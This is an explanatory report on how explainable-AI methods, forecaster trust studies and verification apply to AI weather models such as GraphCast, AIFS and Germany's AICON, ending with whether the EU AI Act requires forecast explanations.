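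In ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box*, Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at the centre, argues that explanations can reveal flaws in the data, such as spurious correlations, and faults in the model, such as oversensitivity to subtle changes in a satellite image. Dramsch wants a trusted body to make the final decision, and to be able to review the forecast first, instead of leaving everything to automated systems. He also describes explanation as one of several diagnostic tools. His colleagues, for example, test whether forecasts hold up when a satellite's measurements are missing.

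According to Higgs (2026), one reason to look beyond a network's outputs is that it may have learned relationships that fit its training data but make no physical sense, and these may fail on weather it has not seen. The fog model FogNet had a fault of this kind, which its developers found with post-hoc methods.

Some faults in AI forecasts are visible without post-hoc explanations. ECMWF's article notes that early AI models predicted Tropical Cyclone Freddy's position well but underestimated its strength. Meteorologists could see this by comparing the forecasts with the storm, and could explain it from the way developers train such models. A post-hoc method is useful if it finds faults that ordinary checks miss, but nobody has counted how many of those it finds.

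The argument also depends on what experts do when explanations conflict. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite research on people who use explanation methods in various fields. Of those interviewed, 84% said they ran into disagreements between methods in their daily work. In an online study, 86% of responses showed people either settling a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. If developers keep whichever map looks most sensible, they are no longer looking for faults.

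Few geoscientists use the methods. According to the ECMWF article, 25.5% of the research papers in one survey mentioned AI and 6.1% mentioned explainable AI. People working on natural hazards prioritised explainability only when paying users or funders required it. This defence also applies mainly to the months before a model goes into service, because a forecaster rarely has time on the day of a storm to find out whether a lead is false.

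### Why do people trust physical models?

Forecasters have relied on numerical weather prediction for decades, although nobody can follow its calculations from start to finish. If that reliance is reasonable, a warning can be trustworthy even when nobody can follow every step of the model that produced it.

O’Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding that can support trust in a complex model:

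| Kind of understanding | What a person knows | Example for a storm forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | How well the model did on a test | Its average error in wind speed last winter |
| Statistical | How outputs relate to inputs | More moisture to the west goes with stronger wind |
| Component-level | Which part of the model caused a success or failure | The cloud scheme makes storms too weak |

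Some researchers argue that post-hoc methods supply only statistical understanding. Climate modellers have often gone further and traced an error to a parameterization, a simplified formula for a process too small for the model's grid, such as cloud formation. They do this partly by comparing many models. Suppose six models simulate too much rain in the tropics, and all six share a cloud parameterization that the others lack. The modellers then have reason to suspect that parameterization, and they can replace it and see whether the error disappears.

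Component-level understanding comes in degrees, and scientists have only some of it for physical climate models. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that the parts of a climate model affect one another while it runs, so its behaviour is not simply the sum of what each part would do alone. Modellers still struggle to explain why some models produce a realistic Madden–Julian oscillation and others don't. A model can also get the right answer because two errors cancel.

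Some AI models also let developers trace errors to particular parts, though to a lesser degree. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of a network with layers that force it to conserve energy. If its energy budget went wrong, developers would know which layers to inspect. NeuralGCM's separate physical core helped researchers trace the noise in its gradients. The experiments that strengthen or weaken single features inside GraphCast have a similar aim, but researchers have to discover the parts of a network that has already been trained.

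O'Loughlin and colleagues don't expect decision-makers to understand how a model's parts work. An emergency manager may only want an account from a credible expert, and experts can gain credibility by being able to say which part of the model is responsible for what. They write about climate projection, where the outcome may be decades away and a record of success is hard to build. Weather forecasters have such a record, so understanding the model's parts matters most to them where that record has few cases.

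*Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes another advantage of physical models. Their developers build in certain balances, such as the conservation of mass. If a model violates one, the developers know they made a mistake in the design or code. An AI model has to learn the same balances from data. Researchers can check that it respects them in the storms they test, but nothing in its structure guarantees that it will do so in other storms.

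### What a forecast record can support

Verification, which in meteorology means comparing forecasts with what happened, is the most direct evidence that a model deserves trust, and it doesn't require knowing how the model works. But Bröcker and colleagues advise caution, because most evaluations of AI models cover a few years at most.

A model's average error over many ordinary days is a poor guide to its error on the worst one. Suppose its temperature forecast for a city is wrong by 1.5°C on 364 days of the year and by 8°C on the hottest day. Its root-mean-square error, the usual summary score, is 1.56°C. If the error on the hottest day had also been 1.5°C, the score would have been 1.50°C. The model failed on the only day when many lives depended on it, but a difference that small in the score could easily go unnoticed.

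Scoring the extremes separately leaves few cases, so a model that misses some events can still get a perfect score by chance. Van Velthoven and colleagues searched a year of global data for heat far beyond the local record and found 28 cases. A model that misses one such event in ten would have about a 5% chance of forecasting all 28 correctly, and a higher chance if several cases belonged to the same heatwave. For a single country with ten cases, a model that misses a quarter of such events would forecast all ten correctly about 6% of the time.

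Testing a model only on disasters creates a different problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicted dangerous heat every day in July would catch every July heatwave. McGovern and colleagues therefore include marginal heatwaves, freezes and severe storms in *Extreme Weather Bench* to penalise false alarms. They also hold that a forecast can be accurate without being valuable. In a heatwave, for instance, the night-time minimum matters as well as the afternoon peak, because people who can't cool down overnight are more likely to die.

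The choice of score also affects the model itself. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that many developers now train models on the same scores used to judge them. Some scores favor forecasts that are too smooth, and others favor forecasts with too much rain. Bröcker and colleagues add that forecast suppliers have an incentive to pick the variables, periods and measures that make their forecasts look good. A good record is therefore more convincing if someone else chose the test. The WMO describes a plan for such tests, which would cover extremes, physical consistency and explainability as well as basic skill.

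Storm Ciarán, which brought severe winds to the UK and continental Europe in November 2023, shows how uneven a model's skill can be. Bröcker and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI models generally got the storm's track right but made its winds too weak, even though storms that form in the same way are common in the training data. They regard performance on unusual storms as an open question, though they note that newer AI ensembles smooth their forecasts much less.

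Physical equations give some reason to expect a model to handle weather more extreme than any on record, but in a comparison by Wessel and colleagues, the physics-based ensemble missed more heat records than the AI ensembles did. Bröcker and colleagues warn that people may hold AI models to a higher standard of transparency than physical ones. That would be a mistake if it led a weather service to reject the better forecast.

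A model's past performance on ordinary days supports trust in its forecast of a record-breaking event only if there is some reason to think it works the same way in both cases. One direct test is to train a model without the most extreme summers and see whether it can forecast them. Physical checks and post-hoc explanations can provide further evidence, and they can add most to verification when used for this purpose.

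### What US forecasters look for

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. Seven looked at a random forest that predicts severe hail, and nine looked at a neural network that predicts storm type. Both products were new to them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the forecasters rated how trustworthy the product seemed, then read six kinds of information about it while thinking aloud, and rated it again.

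| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well its forecasts verified | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| The AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| The training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| The developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a different weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the official hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

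The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8 and the final ones from 3.5 to 9. Three forecasters refused to give a first rating because they knew too little. Another forecaster raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops over time, as forecasters study a product, try it on past cases and watch it perform in real weather.

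Nearly every kind of information raised trust, which makes the ratings hard to interpret. Forecasters may have learned that the products were good, or may have felt more comfortable with something familiar. The study didn't include a deliberately poor product, so it can't show whether the information would have helped forecasters reject one.

Before the interviews, the forecasters also said which of 20 features of a forecasting product were essential. At least half named its failure modes, its verification and the ability to compare it with observations, for both training and daily use. The 20 features also included input rankings and attribution heatmaps, but Cains and colleagues do not list either among the features that at least half the forecasters called essential.

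Forecasters still have uses for explanations. One saw a high probability of a rotating storm in an unexpected place, behind a line of other storms, and wanted to check the inputs to see what had produced that probability. Another wanted to know how the product derived its probabilities, but as training before the storm season, not on the day of a severe event. Several said they already had more information than they had time to use. These comments suggest giving forecasters detailed explanations in advance and a quick way to examine a forecast that looks wrong on the day.

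Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, combined the same 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, so the two studies are not independent. The interviewers did not call the product AI until near the end of the interview for 12 of the 29 forecasters. None of the 12 said learning this lowered their opinion of it. Several forecasters cared little how a product was built as long as it verified well and helped with their work. One said the training data mattered even more for AI than for an ordinary weather model. Wirz and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who dislike new tools may have declined to take part.

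According to McGovern's summary of this research, the forecasters also worried that AI would miss rare events because its training data contained so few of them. They feared that colleagues would rely on it in situations unlike those in the training data, and that some people would find it too much of a black box to use with confidence.

A larger survey, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, asked 133 forecasters, researchers and students at a US testbed in 2021 what makes a new product useful. It also found few differences between how they judged machine-learning products and traditional ones.

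### An explanation interface in South Korea

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, tested explanations on forecasters more directly. Their neural network uses an hour of radar images to predict whether each of the next six hours will have no rain, light rain or heavy rain. After a year of meetings with meteorologists, they chose to explain how well the model performs in each type of rainfall, why it made a particular forecast, and how confident it is.

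For the performance display, a second network identifies the type of rainfall, and the interface shows the forecast model's past scores for that type. For the confidence display, the team corrected the forecast model's overconfidence, which reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 32 percentage points to 0.3 for forecasts six hours ahead. The team chose integrated gradients to show the reasons for a forecast, because deleting the inputs it ranked highest worsened the forecast faster than deleting those ranked highest by any other method they tried.

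Gradients averaged over 75 cases showed the developers that each forecast depended on radar data within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers that distance in two and a half hours, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the model's forecasts are guesswork from about three hours onwards. This supports the case for using explanations to find faults.

Individual maps were less clear. For one monsoon front, the highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was coming from beyond it. Kim and colleagues regard this as an artifact, but the map may have accurately shown how the network predicted rain that the radar had not yet detected.

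Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration then compared three versions of the interface. Version A showed only the forecast, version B added the three explanations, and version C simplified the reasons and added other weather maps the forecasters had asked for. They used five-point scales to rate whether each explanation was easy to understand, whether they would use it in practice and whether they could trust the forecast.

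The forecasters trusted the forecasts more in versions B and C than in A. The displays of past performance and confidence raised trust somewhat. But the forecasters found the reasons hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use either the reasons or the confidence display at work, because both took too much effort when decisions had to be quick. The method that did best on a test of faithfulness produced the explanation they found hardest to follow.

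### Does more trust lead to better warnings?

Kim and colleagues write that the explanations increased "decision utility", but the forecasters made no decisions in the study, and four people are too few to establish much about trust either. Trust should also have depended on lead time, because the model's F1 score for heavy rain was 0.60 one hour ahead and only 0.13 six hours ahead. A good explanation should have made forecasters more willing to rely on the one-hour forecast and less willing to rely on the six-hour one, but the published trust ratings don't separate the two.

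Explanations can increase a forecaster's trust in a model and still lead to fewer correct forecasts. In an invented example, a model makes 100 yes-or-no flood forecasts and gets 70 right. A forecaster overrules it 20 times, 15 of them correctly, which raises the total to 80. With explanations on the screen, the same forecaster finds the model more convincing and overrules it only 10 times, 6 of them correctly, so the total is only 72.

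People's impressions of a model can also differ from its scores. In a 2024 testbed that McGovern describes, participants compared seven-day forecasts from three AI models with those from GFS, a US physics-based model. They rated GFS the best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, one of the AI models, the best on 4. GFS ranked first less often on the objective scores. McGovern thinks participants probably liked the more realistic detail in the GFS forecasts. Appearances may have misled them, or they may have valued something the scores didn't measure.

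Public confidence is a separate matter, since most people see a warning but not the model behind it. In *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, the Met Office reports a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults, who rated their confidence in using different types of forecast for everyday and high-stakes decisions. This survey also measured stated confidence rather than how people respond when a warning arrives.

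None of these studies measured whether an explanation led anyone to issue a better warning. As a next step, Cains and colleagues propose comparing forecasters' answers with their behaviour in real training or operations. A suitable experiment would ask forecasters to issue warnings for archived storms within a time limit. Some would see only the AI forecast, some would also see its record in similar weather, and others would see an explanation as well. The model would have to be badly wrong in several cases, to test whether an explanation helps forecasters notice its errors.

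## Which approach is used for which forecasting task?

Developers mostly use transparent models when a forecast depends on a few meaningful inputs, and post-hoc methods when it depends on whole weather maps. The weather services behind two operational global models, AIFS and Germany's AICON, publish very little about explaining the forecasts to forecasters, although they publish a great deal about forecast accuracy.

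### How common is each approach?

Vu and colleagues say that most studies of extreme weather favour post-hoc methods, but give no count. Two reviews count studies, although neither covers extreme weather as a whole.

*A Review of XAI Methods Applications in Forecasting Runoff and Water Level* (Bramm, Matrenin and Khalyasmaa, 2025) examined 83 studies of river flow, water levels and reservoir inflow. Of these, 29 used only post-hoc methods, 31 only intrinsic ones and 23 both. In total, 52 studies used a post-hoc method and 54 an intrinsic one. These counts do not support the claim by Levinkopf and colleagues, who cite the review as evidence, that hydrology relies predominantly on post-hoc attribution.

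However, the intrinsic methods in the review are mainly attention mechanisms, and Bramm and colleagues say that anyone who uses attention weights for hydrological reasoning should check them with post-hoc methods. Attention networks should count as opaque if a person can't work out how changing an input affects the output. If they do count as opaque, far fewer than 54 studies used a transparent model, and Levinkopf and colleagues' description may be roughly right, though the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

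The other review, *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science* (Tosan, Nourani and colleagues, 2026), covers 87 studies from 2021 to 2025, mostly on landslides and floods. The most common models combined decision trees, and SHAP was the "de facto standard" for explaining them.

Both reviews probably undercount transparent models because of their search terms. Tosan and colleagues searched for terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretability", "SHAP" or "LIME", and Bramm and colleagues used a similar list. Researchers who forecast floods with an ordinary logistic regression have no reason to use any of these terms in their paper. The counts therefore reflect what researchers do when they set out to explain a model, and are weak evidence of which models forecasters rely on.

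A study can also use a post-hoc method without explaining any forecast. Bramm and colleagues criticise two studies that averaged SHAP scores and used them only to discard weak inputs. Tosan and colleagues see this use more positively, as a sign that explanation methods are becoming part of model building. Discarding weak inputs may well improve a model, but it doesn't tell a forecaster why today's flood risk is high.

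### Forecasts of a single hazard

Transparent models are best established in forecasts of sudden strengthening in tropical cyclones, for which the US National Hurricane Center combines several simple statistical models. Simple models suit this task because decades of research have identified a few useful predictors, and there are too few cases to train a complicated model safely.

Wildfire researchers also use fairly few inputs, but they often choose an opaque model and explain it with SHAP. Vu and colleagues designed a chart that shows how an input's influence changes over time, which standard SHAP charts don't show. Each row is an input and each column is one of the days before the fire. A dot's colour shows whether the input raised or lowered the prediction, and its size shows by how much. They intended the chart for emergency planners as well as scientists, though planners would still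 need to know what the SHAP scores measure.

Flood forecasters particularly need reasons in plain words. According to Levinkopf and colleagues, public authorities routinely attach a cause to a flood forecast, such as long rain on saturated soil, to make the forecast more credible. A hydrologist can often identify that cause from rain and soil measurements without looking inside the model. The cause then explains the expected flood, but not why the model predicted it.

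Hydrologists can use SHAP to find the value at which an input starts to affect a forecast. Bramm and colleagues describe a study of Indian rivers in which researchers calculated SHAP scores for every test case and compared them by month. The scores showed a temperature threshold linked to snowmelt, with an especially strong effect in the Indus and Chenab basins. Hydrologists can easily compare such a threshold with field measurements, and a developer could then build it into a simpler model.

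The Colorado State random forests predict severe thunderstorms in the United States from thousands of overlapping inputs, because nobody knows in advance which place and hour will matter most. Forecasters use the probabilities operationally, but the post-hoc explanations have so far come from research studies.

### Heatwaves weeks ahead

There is no standard approach to explaining heatwave forecasts made weeks ahead. The comparison of four models for France supported using simple models when records are short, and the prototype network for Alaska was also an attempt to keep the reasoning readable. Both are research projects, and neither shows which approach a weather service would choose for routine forecasts.

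### Global forecasts and their failures

Developers of global models mostly have to use post-hoc explanation, because no transparent model can forecast the whole atmosphere. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that the atmosphere's nonlinearity limits explanation methods from other fields. They see more promise in searching a network's internal values for specific weather patterns, as researchers did with GraphCast's cyclone features. Koprolin and colleagues released GeoXplain for explaining individual forecasts. Its display and its connection to the Aurora model are separate software packages, which should make it easier to connect other models.

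Mahendran and colleagues list finding out what went wrong after a bad forecast as one way weather services could use explanations, but they give no worked example. They point out that if a physics-based model produces too much rain, developers can start by checking the equations and settings that involve moisture. A neural network has no separate moisture terms to inspect.

Meteorologists have used adjoints of physics-based models to study failed forecasts, such as the one for the January 2000 snowstorm. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the research that corrected GraphCast's starting state. That research needed a second model to separate errors in the starting state from GraphCast's own errors.

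Hydrologists have also explained errors across many forecasts. Bramm and colleagues describe a study that sorted cases into four groups by the size of the error, then used SHAP to find which inputs went with larger or smaller errors in each group. This method can reveal a recurring weakness, such as poor forecasts when snow is deep. It is less useful for explaining a single unusual failure, because other cases in the group may not share its cause.

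### Which observations help most?

Weather services also want to know how much each satellite or weather station improves a forecast. Mahendran and colleagues explain that AIFS is poorly suited to this question because its inputs are values on a grid. A separate data assimilation system computes those values by combining observations with an earlier forecast. A gradient might show that an AIFS forecast depended on humidity west of Ireland, but not which instrument measured it. Identifying the instrument would also require tracing the humidity back through the assimilation system.

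ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP model avoids this problem because it takes measurements directly as inputs.

| Task | Usual approach | Main reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard probability from a few predictors | Transparent models for cyclones; often SHAP for wildfires and floods | People already know many of the useful inputs | US National Hurricane Center's combined probability, in operation since 2024 |
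| Severe-storm guidance | Random forests with post-hoc explanations | Thousands of overlapping inputs | Colorado State forests, operational, with explanations from research |
| Heatwaves weeks ahead | Not settled | Few past cases and weak signals | Four-model comparison for France, research |
| Global forecasting | Post-hoc | No transparent alternative | GeoXplain for Aurora, research tool |
| Analysis after a failed forecast | Post-hoc, usually with gradients | The outcome is known, so gradients can trace the error | Corrections to GraphCast's starting state, research |
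| Valuing observations | Post-hoc, with gradients | One backward pass covers every observation | GraphDOP, experimental |
| Research into causes | Post-hoc maps, followed by expert judgement | Scientists don't know which patterns to look for | Indochina heatwaves, by Wei and colleagues |

### What comes before a heatwave in Indochina?

Scientists sometimes explain a model to learn about the weather itself. Wei and colleagues used their method, XAI4Extremes, to look for conditions that lead to heatwaves in Indochina during the dry season, from February to May. They trained a transformer to predict whether a heatwave was about to begin, using maps of 23 weather variables from the previous seven days.

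A grid point counted as having a heatwave if its daily maximum temperature stayed among the hottest 10% for that time of year for at least three days. A regional heatwave began when unusually many grid points in Indochina met this condition. The dataset covers 1959 to 2022 and contains 720 cases, of which about one in six are heatwaves.

Wei and colleagues tried four post-hoc methods on the network and chose integrated gradients because it did best in their evaluation. For each correctly predicted heatwave, it produced relevance maps showing where and when each variable had contributed to the prediction. They called these maps the "machine view" and compared them with a "human view", which consisted of existing knowledge about heatwaves and maps of how far each variable had departed from normal before the heatwaves.

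The temperature 11 to 12 km above the ground became more relevant to the network over the decades, both over India and the Indian Ocean and over a region further east that included part of the Pacific. The maps of departures from normal also showed warming at that height. Near the ground, the departures from normal rose strongly but their relevance did not, so relevance did not simply increase wherever the temperature had.

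Wei and colleagues suggest that warm air at that height makes it harder for air below to rise and form clouds, so more sunshine reaches the ground. This explanation is plausible, and the comparison was useful because it gave the experts a specific idea to investigate. But the comparison doesn't show that warmer air aloft caused the heatwaves. The team assumes that the network can identify causal patterns, and lists proving this as an open problem.

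An invented example shows how a faithful relevance map can highlight something that has no effect. Suppose El Niño occurs in a quarter of years and raises the chance of a heatwave from 10% to 40% by reducing cloud. The upper air is also warm in 90% of El Niño years but only 10% of other years. Even if that warmth has no effect on the surface, heatwaves will occur in nearly a third of years with warm upper air and about a ninth of the rest. A network given data on the upper air but not on El Niño will learn to use upper-air warmth to predict heatwaves, and its relevance map will correctly show that it does so.

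Changing the upper-air temperature and rerunning the network would test only what the network had learned. A better test would be to change that temperature in a physics-based model, keep the other starting conditions the same, and see whether fewer clouds formed.

The rising relevance is also hard to interpret because the same trained network produced the maps for every period, so the trend could partly reflect warmer inputs rather than a stronger link between the upper air and heatwaves. For example, if a model adds 0.5 points to its output for each degree of warmth, integrated gradients will attribute 0.5 points to air 1°C above the reference and 1 point to air 2°C above it, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Training separate networks on early and late decades would help to distinguish the two explanations, but each network would have very few heatwaves to learn from.

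The number of cases is already small. The published detection rates imply that the network found 62 of the 120 heatwaves, between 9 and 16 in each of the five periods. In the last period, which the team kept for testing, it found 16 of 24 and raised one false alarm. Its accuracy in that period was 94%, but always forecasting "no heatwave" would have scored 83%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that its performance needs to improve.

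As in the wildfire study, the explanations also leave out the events the model missed, here 58 heatwaves. If the upper air was just as warm before many of those, or before days without a heatwave, warm upper air would be a less useful warning sign than the maps suggest. The team also removed the long-term warming trend when defining heatwaves, to spread them fairly evenly over the record. This makes sense for training, but it means the study can't show whether warming of the upper air has made heatwaves more common.

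### What do weather services publish about their AI models?

Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has run AICON in full operation since 2 March 2026 and bases its official warnings partly on the model's forecasts. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe in *AICON* how DWD built, trained and tested the model, but they do not describe any method for explaining its forecasts.

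DWD instead gave forecasters time to become familiar with the model. AICON began running around the clock in September 2025, and forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and with other systems. They concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and pressure in Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead. They found AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work, but it forecast rain along weather fronts better than rain from convection and tended to underestimate strong winds.

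This kind of knowledge is close to what US forecasters asked for in interviews, where many called a product's failure modes essential information. A forecaster who knows that AICON underestimates strong winds can allow for it without seeing an attribution map. But a general tendency doesn't show how large the error will be in a particular storm. Göcke and colleagues report no measurements from the forecasters' trial, so the effect on forecasters' decisions is unknown.

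They also suggest that forecasters may find AICON more trustworthy because its predictions change less from one run to the next. Their measure adds a penalty whenever a new forecast is further from the eventual outcome than the previous one. Successive forecasts of 90, 92 and 94 km/h for Saturday's gusts would get no penalty, even if the gusts reached 120 km/h. Consistency makes a forecast easier to use, but it could also make a forecaster too confident in forecasts that keep underestimating a storm.

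One known fault in AICON would be a good test for post-hoc methods. After about three days, the model starts to produce unrealistically heavy rain at the same isolated coastal grid points each time. Early versions of AIFS had a similar problem, which its developers fixed by giving soil moisture less weight in training. DWD is still investigating the cause in AICON. Gradients for the rain at an affected point could show whether soil moisture is also responsible in AICON.

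Those gradients would need to cover AICON's location-specific parameters as well as its weather inputs. These parameters make up about 75% of the model's trainable total and are attached to particular grid points and the connections between them. They stay the same in every forecast and may represent local geography, but nobody assigned them a meaning. An explanation limited to weather variables would leave them out, even though they are an obvious place to look for faults that recur at the same locations.

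AICON also can't repeat a forecast exactly, because DWD decided that exact reproducibility would take too much computing time. Anyone who reruns a failed forecast to explain it should first check that the rerun contains the same error.

*Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), which ECMWF commissioned, gives the clearest published advice for AIFS. It grades each recommendation for developers by importance. Developers "must" check forecasts against real-world data and compare them with physics-based models, and "should" test whether the output is physically plausible. Depending on the use, they "could" consider explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, and should then record why they chose them.

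Mahendran and colleagues, writing for the same project, are somewhat more favourable and recommend that developers adopt and evaluate explanation methods. But they warn that some methods need too much computation for a model the size of AIFS. Others may show that humidity mattered without showing how the model linked it to distant weather, such as a change in the jet stream.

ECMWF researchers use post-hoc methods, including in the studies of GraphDOP, but neither the guidelines nor the AICON paper describes forecasters seeing explanations during routine shifts. The South Korean interface came closer, but only in a small trial. Bröcker and colleagues propose using explanation tools earlier, in the standard tests that compare models. Specialists would then have time to study the results, and forecasters could receive a short account of any weaknesses the specialists found.

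### Does the EU AI Act require explanations?

The EU's AI Act does not require a weather service to explain an ordinary forecast. It requires explanations or human oversight in some other settings, which is partly why researchers have given conflicting accounts of the law.

Bröcker and colleagues write that the law will require AI systems to be explainable, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite them for the claim that such requirements are beginning to appear. The supporting passage is recital 27 of the Act, which says transparency includes "appropriate traceability and explainability". But a recital is introductory text that helps people interpret a law. It doesn't create a duty by itself, and this one describes ethical principles that the Act calls non-binding.

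Mahendran and colleagues say that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for national governments. A more direct reason is that the Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. Weather forecasting is not among the eight areas of use listed in Annex III, which include employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

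A hazard model could still be high-risk if it was built for a use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in running the water or electricity supply, or setting priorities for sending out emergency services. A wildfire model that decides which fire crews to send first might therefore qualify, but a public map of fire risk would not.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". It does not require a transparent model or specify a post-hoc method. A developer might be able to comply with clear documentation, training and a good display of uncertainty, although regulators and courts have not yet settled how much is enough.

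These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, but did not change them. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and bought the EU more time.

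Some transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, including a duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI. A weather service's chatbot may therefore have to identify itself as AI, but this rule doesn't require it to explain its storm forecasts.

Weather services can still adopt stricter rules voluntarily. Mahendran and colleagues recommend codes of conduct that cover human oversight and security. Bröcker and colleagues suggest independent reports on AI weather models, similar to consumer product reviews. They suggest that professional societies might check models from public services and private companies.
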